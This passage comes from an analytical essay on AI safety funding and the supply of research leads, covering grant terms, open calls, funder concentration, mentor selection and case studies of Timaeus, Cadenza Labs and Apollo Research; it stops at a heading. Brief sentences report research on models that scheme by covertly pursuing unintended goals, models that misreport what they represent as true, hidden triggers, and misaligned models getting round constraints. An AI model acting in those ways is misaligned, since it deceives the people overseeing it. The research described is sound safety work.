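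*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares how two kinds of funding affected the work of American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction, tends to forgive a slow start at the first review, and reduces funding gradually if it decides to stop. Grants from the National Institutes of Health usually last three to five years, pay for a specified project and are harder to renew after a failure. The researchers matched 73 Hughes investigators with similar scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. After their appointment, the Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers among the top 1% by citations. They also had about 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had published before.

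The increase in both hits and flops is what one would expect if secure funding encourages people to take risks. However, the Institute did not choose its investigators at random, and it may have spotted promise that the matching missed. Its grants are also generous, so the amount of money could explain part of the difference. Everyone in the study already ran a laboratory, so the results can inform how funders treat leads they have found, but not how to find them.

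A new lead with a 12-month grant who must ask for renewal four months before it ends has eight months to produce something impressive. The rational choice is a safe project with quick results, probably an extension of someone else's work. A funder that then judges this person to lack an original agenda is partly seeing the effect of its own grant terms. Longer grants would also give grantmakers fewer renewals to review, leaving more time for people nobody has assessed yet.

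### Two open calls

An open call should be a good way to measure supply, because anyone can apply. But the terms of two large calls, and the outcome of the second, show that how much we can learn from one depends heavily on what the funder reports afterwards.

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million in grants, funded in partnership with Eric Schmidt. Academic groups, nonprofits and individuals could ask for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Applicants needed no experience of alignment research, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. These terms removed two of the usual obstacles, the long wait and the need for a track record in the field. But $10 million could pay for at most a hundred grants, even at the minimum size, so a low success rate would not show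 that the applicants were weak. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the call in May 2024.

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute judged all of them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and team strength, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a final board assessed the full proposals. Sixty got funding, or about 7.5% of all applicants and 59% of the shortlist.

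Rates this low are common. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that the Institute's grants for protecting society from AI risks went to 20 of more than 300 applicants. Outside AI safety, the blog Astral Codex Ten's general grants programme funded 42 of 654. Its organiser wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that many of the refused ideas were great, and that some lost out because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth, others because of conflicts of interest or a lack of money. An acceptance rate of 6% is evidently possible when many proposals are good, and also when very few are, as in the corrigibility round.

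There is better evidence for the Alignment Project, because its budget grew from just over £15 million to £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not affect the selection process and would increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the current round could fund. The average award was £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution paid for about 12 projects. Without it, the Institute would presumably have refused about a dozen proposals that its reviewers had already approved, for lack of money rather than a lack of grantmakers or good applicants.

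OpenAI had an interest in describing the projects it paid for as good, and it's too early to know how they will turn out. The Institute did not publish an opinion of the 41 shortlisted proposals it refused. But those proposals had passed a first assessment that nearly nine in ten applicants failed, and the Institute's staff had then helped with them. Funding all 41 at the average size would have cost about £18 million ($25 million). That is less than Muehlhauser expects one new grantmaker to move in a year, and reviewers had already done most of the work. Coefficient Giving is not among the programme's listed backers, though it may have funded some of the applicants separately. A funder with too much money and too few staff might reasonably ask other programmes for their shortlists.

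It is less certain that this would produce new research leads. The three projects the Institute chose to describe belong to LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris; and the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli. All of these people were leading research long before the grants. Such grants bring experienced leads into the field from elsewhere, so they aren't evidence that the field is overlooking unproven people. It would be more informative to know how many of the 800 applicants had ever run a group, and the success rates of those who had and those who hadn't. The Institute must have most of this data.

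When UK AISI announced the awards, it promised a second round for the summer. It has since said on its programme page, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to make other academic grants. The 41 applicants who came close and the roughly 700 who did not will have to look for another funder or wait.

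## Whether funders and mentors favour familiar research agendas

Research leads choose their own direction, so anyone judging a would-be lead has to judge the direction as well. Suppose a mathematician plans to spend five years on a theory of how AI agents reason about themselves, and every grantmaker who reads the plan expects it to lead nowhere. They will probably conclude that the mathematician lacks research taste, and will leave this person out when asked how many people could lead. Critics suspect this happens a lot. If they are right, the reported shortage is partly a shortage of people who share the funders' views, because capable people with unfashionable agendas aren't counted as leads.

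### One funder's limits

The main philanthropic funders gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025, according to rough public figures that count some money twice. Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70% of this. Plans and estimates for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, with Coefficient Giving's share falling to about 56%. Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation are likely to provide about three quarters of the rest, so a researcher turned down by Coefficient Giving still has few other large funders to try.

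A funder this dominant can shape the field through decisions that have little to do with any particular proposal. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in January 2025 that many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. He added that Good Ventures, which provides most of the money Coefficient Giving spends, had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. Most of these, such as Republican-leaning think tanks, were outside technical research, but they also included organisations close to the rationalist community. One of those organisations was MIRI, which was for many years the main centre of agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoning agent would behave.

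Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal AI safety grants, because it is badly placed to fund them itself. If so, good people working on such projects can go unfunded even though nobody has judged them weak.

### Lists of wanted topics

In early 2025 the same organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas and marks eight as favourites, including tests of whether misaligned models could get round the systems meant to constrain them. Three areas faced a high bar: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. New organisations also faced a higher bar than other applicants. Someone who wanted to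 found a group around a new approach to aligning superintelligence therefore had to clear both bars, even though Open Philanthropy doubted that existing techniques would work on AI far more capable than people.

Open Philanthropy admitted that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. It gave research outside the list lower priority, though it may have wanted such work badly and still expected most proposals for it to be poor. The way grantmakers compile these lists probably adds to the bias. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a fellowship for junior grantmakers, who may write a section of a future call, drawing on a long literature review and the opinions of many outside experts. A topic with little literature and no recognised experts is unlikely to get onto a list compiled this way.

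Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in 2026 to find founders for safety projects, is more open. It too has a list of ideas, each endorsed by a grantmaker, but Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* calls the list far from comprehensive, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* invites applicants with a better idea to pitch it. An unusual proposal also has fewer people to convince than before, because a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

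### Mentors and their advisers

Newcomers on fellowships mostly work on their mentors' agendas, so whoever picks the mentors also influences which agendas grow. When Haimes asked how MATS picks mentors, Ryan Kidd said he had tried from the start to understand and replicate how Open Philanthropy made funding decisions, and had built a selection committee from the experts Open Philanthropy would consult.

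For the summer programme, 30 advisers reviewed the 275 people who applied to mentor. MATS accepted roughly the top tenth and rejected roughly the bottom 40%. It filled about half of its places, some 27 of about 55, from the middle group, using past ratings for returning mentors and favouring some new ones whose agendas seemed to deserve a boost. This is a serious attempt to include unusual work, but it can't help a mentor whose agenda most advisers consider hopeless, because MATS rejects that person with the bottom 40%.

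Haimes worried that MATS was choosing mentors to suit its funder. Kidd denied this, saying that MATS had not consulted Coefficient Giving about mentors for at least two and a half years, and that other funders had been choosier about the research they wanted it to support. But MATS may still choose mentors who suit Coefficient Giving, without direct pressure, if both organisations trust similar experts. Kidd also mentioned using the committee's opinions and Coefficient Giving's funding decisions to judge whether the organisations that MATS alumni join or found are doing good work. If the experts shared a mistaken view of some agenda, these checks would not reveal it.

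### Starting with someone else's agenda

Marius Hobbhahn, who wanted many more safety organisations, thought that a new group didn't need a great agenda and could replicate or extend other people's work for a year or so, build its skills, and develop its own ideas later. Joe Collman objected to this in a comment on plans for an incubator for AI safety organisations.

Collman expected new groups to choose problems that weren't especially neglected, because jobs and skills already exist for those problems. An incubator can also judge a team's efficiency more easily than its research direction. It will tend to measure progress by the same indicators as everyone else, which helps its groups get funding but draws them towards popular topics. A group could change direction later, but Collman thought this was uncommon unless the founders had intended it from the start.

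By this argument, making it easier to found any group mostly produces more groups in popular areas. Collman still supported the incubator, but wanted it to give extra help to people whose ideas are hard to explain. He also thought Hobbhahn had left out the option of spending time understanding the problem before committing to any agenda. Six months of funding doesn't really allow this, so Collman suggested guaranteeing at least two years, if necessary to the people involved instead of the organisation.

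The weakest step in the argument is the claim that groups rarely change direction, for which Collman gave no figures. Comparing what groups proposed when they started with what they were doing three years later could test it. If most had moved on to questions of their own, Hobbhahn's approach would produce new agendas, but with a delay.

Employers' preferences add to the incentives Collman described. Employers told MATS they mostly wanted Iterators, but MATS Research suggested that training people who set new agendas may be worth more to the field than training more people for existing ones. A fellowship whose staff measure its success by how many participants find jobs will therefore tend to train Iterators, even if the staff think the field needs more Connectors.

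### The case for selective funders

Funders can reply that judging the agenda is part of judging the lead. Someone who can keep a team working on a worthless problem isn't much use as a research lead. Popular agendas have usually survived criticism from many people, while unusual ones often haven't faced any, so a higher proportion of the unusual ones may be bad.

Kidd told Haimes that funders such as Longview and the Navigation Fund try to fill the gaps Coefficient Giving leaves and find it very hard to identify any worth filling. Luke Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025) blames the gaps mainly on a lack of promising applications for most of the work that funders want. Kidd and Muehlhauser know the field well, but critics dispute this kind of judgement about what is promising. Some researchers may also see a list of wanted topics and not bother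 to apply.

Other funders support somewhat different work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out about $34 million in its 2025 round, 86% of it for AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The priorities of its donor, Jaan Tallinn, include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic Ventures is interested in cooperation between advanced AI systems and in whether AI systems can be harmed. People who direct money through Manifund have given $25,000 to PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into the field, and $85,000 towards a feature film about humanity gradually losing power. OpenAI contributed to the UK's Alignment Project partly to support conceptual approaches outside the AI companies.

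These alternatives are less helpful than they look for a would-be lead with an unusual technical agenda. Many of the differences between funders concern policy and advocacy, and grants for more unusual projects tend to be small. The larger funders also often back the same organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research nonprofit's main supporters.

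The best evidence against the charge is Coefficient Giving's recent grants. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines theory with experiments to find more rigorous reasons to trust an AI system. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The sum is nearly half of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in all of 2025. It also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

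These grants show that funding is not limited to familiar experiments on language models, but the recipients were already well known. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. His co-founder Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured academic post to apply singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. A theoretical agenda can therefore attract a lot of money when an established researcher proposes it, but the grants are little evidence of how an unknown researcher with the same agenda would fare.

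Resolution may improve that person's chances, because part of its grant is for funding alignment research by others. But Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes this budget as small and names Coefficient Giving as the organisation's only initial funder. Funding for theory has grown enormously, but it still comes largely from one funder.

### Papers, people and money by research area

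Comparing funders' grants with the full range of research under way would show which areas they neglect. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers about 70 agendas and, for many of them, lists funders and gives rough estimates of how many people work on them. Some of the largest depend mainly on industry, including adjusting models' behaviour through training (more than 500 people) and building filters and monitors around models (over 100). The review lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of much smaller agendas, such as the study of strange behaviour in language models (5 to 20 people). Companies' spending therefore explains much of why mainstream methods dominate, whatever philanthropists prefer.

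The review is less useful for finding agendas that everyone has overlooked. Its team worked from public papers and posts, and acknowledges in *Methodology* that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write papers about. The team also did not add up funding, and Coefficient Giving paid for the project. But someone could sort Coefficient Giving's 226 published AI safety grants from 2025, and the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund backed that year, by the review's categories. That would take weeks and would at least show which known agendas receive almost nothing.

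*Whose Safety?* (2026) found that theoretical work on agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and limiting models rose from 18% to 60%. However, the 2020 percentages are consistent with a total of just 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations. Six papers would also be 0.6% of 1,000, so the number of agent foundations papers may have stayed the same while the rest of the field grew.

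Parts of the field have grown that fast. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on training models from human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time the method was standard in the industry. Many researchers probably moved into this area because language models gave them something to experiment on, whether or not funders encouraged them. An area that doesn't grow during such a boom may have lacked money or run out of good ideas, and we can't tell which from paper counts.

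*Expert Survey* (2025) provides ratings of research areas that don't depend on a funder's list. Experts rated each area by importance and tractability, counting it as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements. Securing the AI supply chain scored high on importance but low on tractability, and *Expert Survey* suggests that such areas might need large, long-term public investment. Even a good agenda would score poorly on tractability under this definition if it needed ten years to produce results.

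### What a fair test could look like

Researchers don't agree on how to recognise success before very advanced AI exists, so nobody can settle the dispute by checking which agendas turned out well. Coefficient Giving warns prospective founders that they will get little feedback and that experts disagree on fundamental assumptions. Citation counts favour crowded areas because more people there can cite each paper. Later funding shows that a funder found the work promising, but not that the work made AI safer.

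Experienced researchers disagree even about fairly mainstream work. In the comments on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, one researcher was sad that the 2025 call included so little on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. This researcher wanted more work on methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and learn from a judge's verdict. Another replied that companies would adopt such methods anyway if they made models more useful, and would probably ignore them otherwise. The second researcher preferred ambitious new approaches, but the first expected little from them. The second eventually admitted to being at least partly wrong, and they agreed that some kinds of work on debate were worth doing but missing from the call.

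A funder could test whether reviewers favour familiar agendas by collecting 60 proposals, 20 from each of three schools of research, removing the names and references, and asking reviewers from all three schools to score every proposal. If theorists gave the theoretical proposals an average of 4 out of 5 and experimenters gave them 2.5, the gap would show that a proposal's chances depend on who reviews it, though not which reviewers are right.

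The rankings within each school would be more informative. If theorists and experimenters picked the same five theoretical proposals as the best, even a funder who doubted the approach could identify its most capable people. If the theorists also thought most of the theoretical proposals were bad, a shortage of good proposals would be a better explanation than prejudice.

The funder could show the applicants' names to a random half of the reviewers to separate a preference for familiar agendas from a preference for familiar people. Because the field is small, some of the other reviewers would guess who wrote the more unusual proposals, so the comparison would probably understate how much names matter.

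A commenter on the 2025 call suggested another workaround, paying for useful research after it is finished. Funders would then judge results instead of plans, which would help people whose ideas sound odd in advance. But those people would still need an income in the meantime, and funders would still have to agree on which results were useful.

A funder could also back some of the disputed proposals. Funding ten small theory groups at $500,000 a year each would cost $10 million over two years, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The funder could choose the proposals on which the schools disagreed most, and ask supporters and critics to write down beforehand which results would change their minds.

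## Whether start-up money produces new research groups

Funding ten small groups helps only if ten people are ready to start them. Marius Hobbhahn believed in 2023 that many more than ten were ready, and that a modest standard grant would prompt them to start groups. Funders have since supported enough new groups to test parts of his argument.

### Hobbhahn's case for starter grants

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn thought AI safety was an exception to the rule that joining an organisation is wiser than founding one, because existing organisations were growing far too slowly. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked on AI safety, compared with about 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and about 400,000 on the Apollo programme. If making AI safe is comparably hard and transformative AI arrives around 2040, the field has to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected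 transformative AI by 2033 or sooner and wanted tenfold growth every two years, but he doubted that existing organisations could grow that fast.

He called this speculative, and the comparison is loose, since most Manhattan Project workers built and ran plants. But his complaint about slow growth holds under much weaker assumptions. At the 21% a year that McAleese estimated for technical staff, tenfold growth takes 12 years. A commenter who had asked several organisations why they didn't just hire more people concluded that expansion is harder than it looks, because large organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one project's mistakes hurt the reputation of the others.

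Hobbhahn also argued that little would be lost even if more than half of the new groups failed. Most of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and some would have joined teams making AI more capable. After a failure, they could take their experience to a surviving group. He replied to people who worried that new groups would keep researchers from the AI companies' safety teams that the companies had more money, status and computing power, and could probably hire away anyone they wanted.

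This leaves out the grantmaker's time. Investigating a new group can take time that would otherwise have gone to making other grants worth as much as the group is asking for. The argument also works only for founders without a good alternative, because a capable researcher who leaves a productive team to spend a year on hiring and fundraising gives up research they would otherwise have done.

People usually learn to lead research at an established organisation or a university, and then big companies hire them, so few start their own groups. Hobbhahn thought it was a mistake to wait for experienced founders, because less experienced ones would make many errors early on but grow into the job, and some had already managed teams in other industries.

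He therefore wanted funders to advertise a "starter package". In one version, up to five people would get $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year, to cover salaries, computing and an office. In another, five people would share $250,000 to $500,000 for six months. They would find out whether they worked well together and had a promising agenda, and disband if not. He believed many people who were unwilling to found a group would quickly join one once somebody else had committed to it.

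One objection was that the field lacked great agendas rather than organisations. Hobbhahn accepted that this was technically true but asked where agendas were supposed to come from. He expected people to develop them after extending other people's work for a year or so, but Joe Collman doubted this.

Another objection was that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value, and they get jobs anyway. Hobbhahn answered that the field was too small even if only a minority mattered, that exceptional people achieve more with a team around them, and that nobody can reliably pick them in advance. He added that the objection could justify a field of any size, because a few people would still dominate whether it had 10,000 researchers or a million. His point about prediction has held up best, because a moderately good selection process misses many potential leads.

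Several would-be founders introduced themselves in the comments. One had led a team in industry, spent a year and a half on independent alignment research, and been rejected by many safety organisations. This person wanted to start a group but later reported getting a good position through the post, which was apparently enough. Another wanted to found a lab to study the inner workings of models, had friends with PhDs willing to join, and had applied to a few incubators and investors without success. These comments show that some people were willing to found groups, but not how well they would have done.

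### Why Open Philanthropy held founders to a higher bar

Ajeya Cotra replied that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, would be more willing to fund someone's doctorate or career change than to fund the same person to start an organisation. In its experience, seed grants often led to complications that other grants didn't, particularly with younger and less experienced founders. She was also very uncertain how to approach such grants. Senior staff hadn't had time to settle on a policy, so the funder had to think through each application from scratch.

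Cotra didn't say what the complications were. Presumably a doctoral student has a supervisor and a university to fall back on, while employees of a new organisation depend on a founder who may never have managed anyone. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had similar preferences. He expected the Fund to prioritise individual researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations, even if it doubled its fundraising.

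Some founders did meet the bar. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 to Hobbhahn's organisation in June 2023, a few months before Cotra wrote.

Coefficient Giving has since changed its practice, though perhaps not for everyone. In its 2025 call for technical research, it still set a higher bar for new organisations. In 2026 it began recruiting founders through Project Tailwind, and it confirmed a grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on whether Resolution hires successfully and how much computing it needs. Making part of a grant conditional is another way to handle doubts about a new organisation, and a smaller version might suit unproven founders. A funder could pay for six months and agree in advance what the founders would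 need to achieve to get the next year's money.

Since Resolution's founders were already well known, it would help to know how many people without a record of leading research have received money through Project Tailwind.

### Whether the field undervalues its founders

Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks money is only part of the problem. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he argued that the field gives researchers more status than the people who build organisations, and often better pay and better access to offices and advisers. He also argued that people who worry about AI tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, unlike most people who start companies. He said grantmakers had made this worse by sometimes deliberately slowing the growth of young organisations.

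Kidd wanted the field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in eight years. Applications to mentor at MATS were rising by 50% a year, but the number of working researchers was rising by only 25% a year, which would make the field six times larger in eight years. He proposed funding calls for new organisations, with examples of what funders wanted, and networks to introduce founders to advisers and grantmakers.

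He admitted that many of his claims had less support than he would like and that he had a conflict of interest as a founder. He also disclosed on Manifund that he has advised the incubator Catalyze Impact. He noticed that many successful founders, including Beth Barnes and Hobbhahn, also do a lot of research, and took this as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige. It could equally mean that a research organisation needs a founder who understands research.

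One critic with long experience of judging grant applications agreed that more people should found organisations but found Kidd's arguments weak. If the aim is just to employ more people, the critic argued, large organisations such as Anthropic can hire plenty of them. The critic also thought that the most obvious founders in AI safety, those who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, had had a bad or doubtful effect on safety. Ordinary companies learn from the market whether they are useful, but safety organisations have no such check, so their founders' understanding of the problem matters much more. The critic wanted founders to demonstrate that understanding by writing in public, or to learn it from a mentor who had done so.

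Without it, the critic expected young founders to drift into selling AI companies practice tasks for training their models. Kidd knew of only two sellers of such tasks that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. The critic replied that the business had only just become profitable and offered to bet that many more would follow within two years.

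They also disagreed about whether a growing field can keep its standards up. Kidd thought programmes could reject weaker applicants, as MATS had done by cutting its acceptance rate from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic answered that rejected people learn to look like what selectors want, which makes every application less informative and would also lower the acceptance rate. A well-advertised starter grant would have the same problem, because it would attract people who are good at applying for one.

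Another commenter thought people could easily overestimate how much founders multiply others' work, since recruits often switch to easier problems that don't matter. A third argued that safety founders should be cautious, because an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad safety organisation can do unlimited harm. Kidd doubted that many start-ups could do much damage when so much effort already goes into making AI more capable, but he made exceptions for a new frontier AI company and a toxic advocacy group.

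### Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and Apollo

In 2023 Hobbhahn named two agendas he would have funded with at least $500,000 each for a year, although the people behind them were fairly junior. He picked them before anyone knew how they would turn out, so they are a fairer test than success stories chosen afterwards.

One was Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, which became Timaeus. The theory relates what a model learns to how its errors change as training adjusts its internal numbers. Hoogland and three colleagues planned a six-month project to find out whether the theory could help with alignment. They received $143,000 through Manifund in August 2023 and $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). Timaeus got about $600,000 in its first months, slightly more than Hobbhahn's minimum.

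By early 2025 Timaeus had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,557,000 that January (Good Ventures, *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, 2025). Timaeus (2025) reported that small language models learn in distinct stages, as the theory predicted, and that its measurements now worked on models with billions of parameters. In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form a new organisation, then called Sequent and now Resolution. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described the new organisation's plan as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets.

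Timaeus sought $670,000 from donors for four further projects and raised $80,680, according to Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026). Two of the projects contributed to later papers. Timaeus never built the third, a detector for hidden triggers in models, though someone else independently completed a similar project. It dropped the fourth.

The other agenda became Cadenza Labs, a group of four MATS alumni. They wanted to detect from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true, even when it outputs the opposite. Their grant from the Long-Term Future Fund ran out in September 2023. They applied again in October, without knowing when they would get a decision, and asked donors on Manifund for enough to pay four people for three months or five people for six. According to Cadenza's closing report to Manifund, the money it received covered little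 more than a stay in Berkeley for two people, some computing and a conference. The main result was a paper accepted at a workshop.

Cadenza survived anyway. Two of its researchers presented Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors, at the event covered in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*. *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), by Cadenza Labs and NDIF, describes a competition to build such detectors, which Cadenza helped run in summer 2026 with support from Schmidt Sciences and Amazon Web Services. Nineteen teams took part, according to EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*. Cadenza doesn't seem to have published its current staff or income, but having helped run the competition is a fair sign that somebody there can lead.

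The $600,000 may not explain the difference between the two groups. Timaeus's core team included Daniel Murfet, then a professor of mathematics, and one of its first funders had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so funders may have recognized the stronger team. Murfet's involvement also makes Timaeus a weaker example of junior people learning to lead on the job.

Apollo Research grew fastest. It launched in May 2023 with eight people and soon had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund's donors added $335,000 later that year. Together, this funding came to about $290,000 for each of the original eight people, near the top of the range Hobbhahn proposed for others. By 2026 Apollo had around 40 people, a growth rate of more than 60% a year, about three times that of the field.

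In 2024 Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published what its *About Apollo* page calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to a stated mission, and that investors had offered more than it wanted to raise. Philanthropy still pays for some of its research. Apollo has since opened an office in San Francisco, which it planned to expand from three people to more than ten by the end of the year, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

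Apollo Research's hiring has changed as well. In 2023 Hobbhahn thought its applicants could staff a handful of new organisations. In 2026 Apollo said a lack of people was the main obstacle to its work on monitoring AI agents, and that applicants needed no formal background in AI safety. An organisation can have plenty of good applicants for its first few posts but too few once it needs dozens of specialists.

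All three groups still existed in some form three years later, but we can't infer a survival rate from them, because Hobbhahn runs one and knew the other two agendas well. The typical applicant for a starter grant would probably be less promising than the two he thought of first.

### When seed money was easier to get

The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, offered a much larger test in 2022. It gave more than a hundred people budgets to hand out as they saw fit, which is known as regranting. By that summer, the fund reported more than 160 regrants totaling about $30 million, and it had also funded about 70 of more than 1,700 applications to an open call. These grants covered pandemics and other causes as well as AI, and many went to individuals, so the totals don't show how many research groups the money started.

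The exchange collapsed that November. Groups that closed afterwards may have done so because they lost their funder, so even a full list of survivors would be hard to interpret. Cotra recalled that the applicants she then assessed for replacement funding were mostly professors rather than new organisations. This is only slight evidence that the boom created few technical groups, because new founders may have applied elsewhere or given up.

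Conjecture, an alignment research start-up, launched in April 2022 with private investment from Bankman-Fried and several technology investors. Its founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective. The money seems to have drawn in people who were already doing research together unpaid, roughly as Hobbhahn expected starter grants to do.

Manifund has run a smaller version of regranting since 2023, with $5.2 million in grants so far. Its main attraction is speed. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, thought that Timaeus would probably have found other money, but that Manifund's support let it start several months sooner. Hoogland agreed about the timing and added that a public grant from known researchers helped convince later funders.

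Manifund has since made the bolder claim that its $143,000 for Timaeus, had it been an investment, would now be worth $7.6 million, more than all of Manifund's regranting has cost. The calculation credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023, and assumes Manifund's money grew by the same multiple. But an early investor's share shrinks each time a company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20% in 2023 and again in each of the next three years, Manifund's stake would be worth about $3.9 million. More importantly, the calculation measures how much one later funder was willing to pay, which is a poor guide to whether the research made AI safer.

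Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists other successes. A $7,200 grant paid for five weeks of research on AI consciousness by the philosopher Rob Long. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Neuronpedia, which makes tools for studying the inside of models, got its first $2,500 from Manifund, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools. Manifund chose these examples while raising money and didn't say how many of its grants failed. Still, the examples show that a very small grant can sometimes help a founder continue at the right moment.

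Manifund also complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. A reader suggested that when a large funder backs a group, part of the grant should repay whoever funded the group first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar. Repaying early funders would encourage early grants, but it would also reward small funders for guessing what Coefficient Giving will like, which could make it harder for unfamiliar agendas to get started.

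Incubators offer founders training, introductions and sometimes money. Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, the Constellation Incubator and Halcyon Futures all work on AI safety. Kidd credits Halcyon with helping to launch seven organisations, including Transluce and AVERI. But money alone doesn't produce an incubator. Charity Entrepreneurship, which has long incubated charities in other fields, said it had often turned down funding to do the same for AI because none of its staff considered AI the most important cause.

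Zurek knew of no incubator that had published evidence of a shortage of promising founders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations are founded each year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful achieve much. It also cites a figure from MATS that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have founded AI safety organisations. That is a high rate for a programme designed to train researchers, though it includes organisations that do no research and may count co-founders of the same organisation separately. Working side by side for a few months may help future founders as much as formal incubation does.

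### Whether more money brought more founders

The number of founders whom funders want to back has evidently grown more slowly than the funding. In 2023 people who wanted to start groups complained that they couldn't get money, but by 2026 funders were complaining about a shortage of founders they wanted to back. Manifund expects large donations from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI but sees "a lack of good opportunities". Resolution said in its launch announcement that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was one of the bottlenecks to spending the available money.

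Slow training could explain this at least as well as a small supply of potential leads. Timaeus began as a six-month project, and almost three years later it made up half of the founding team of an organisation with $160 million. If funders had backed 20 more groups like it in 2023, they might now have several more experienced founders to choose from. The complaints are also about people who already meet a funder's standards, so they don't rule out the possibility that those standards contribute to the shortage.

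The largest grant of 2026 mostly brings together leads who already had teams. Besides Timaeus and the researchers from the AI Security Institute, Resolution has taken in an existing agent foundations group, whose members hope to use AI to speed up their research (*Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*). Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and it will let research directors choose their own direction and hire their own people. If each lead supervises five to ten others, Resolution will need 4 to 13 leads. It doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and it admits it may compete with smaller groups for the few experienced founders.

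A tenth of Resolution's grant would pay for 32 starter groups at $500,000 each. If a third of them produced a capable lead, the field would gain about ten, a noticeable number when it needs perhaps 90 to 170 in total. We can't judge from the famous cases whether a third is realistic, because they don't show how the typical new group does. Manifund lists all its regrants on a public dashboard, so somebody could find every 2023 grant meant to start a research group, including those not mentioned in fundraising appeals, and check which groups still exist.

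## How often people given the chance run productive programmes

If very few people could lead research, most of those given the money and freedom to try should fail, including many who looked promising. Some small early attempts had roughly this result, and people who think research leads are scarce can cite them as evidence, but the results could also be explained in other ways.

### Why leads might be rare

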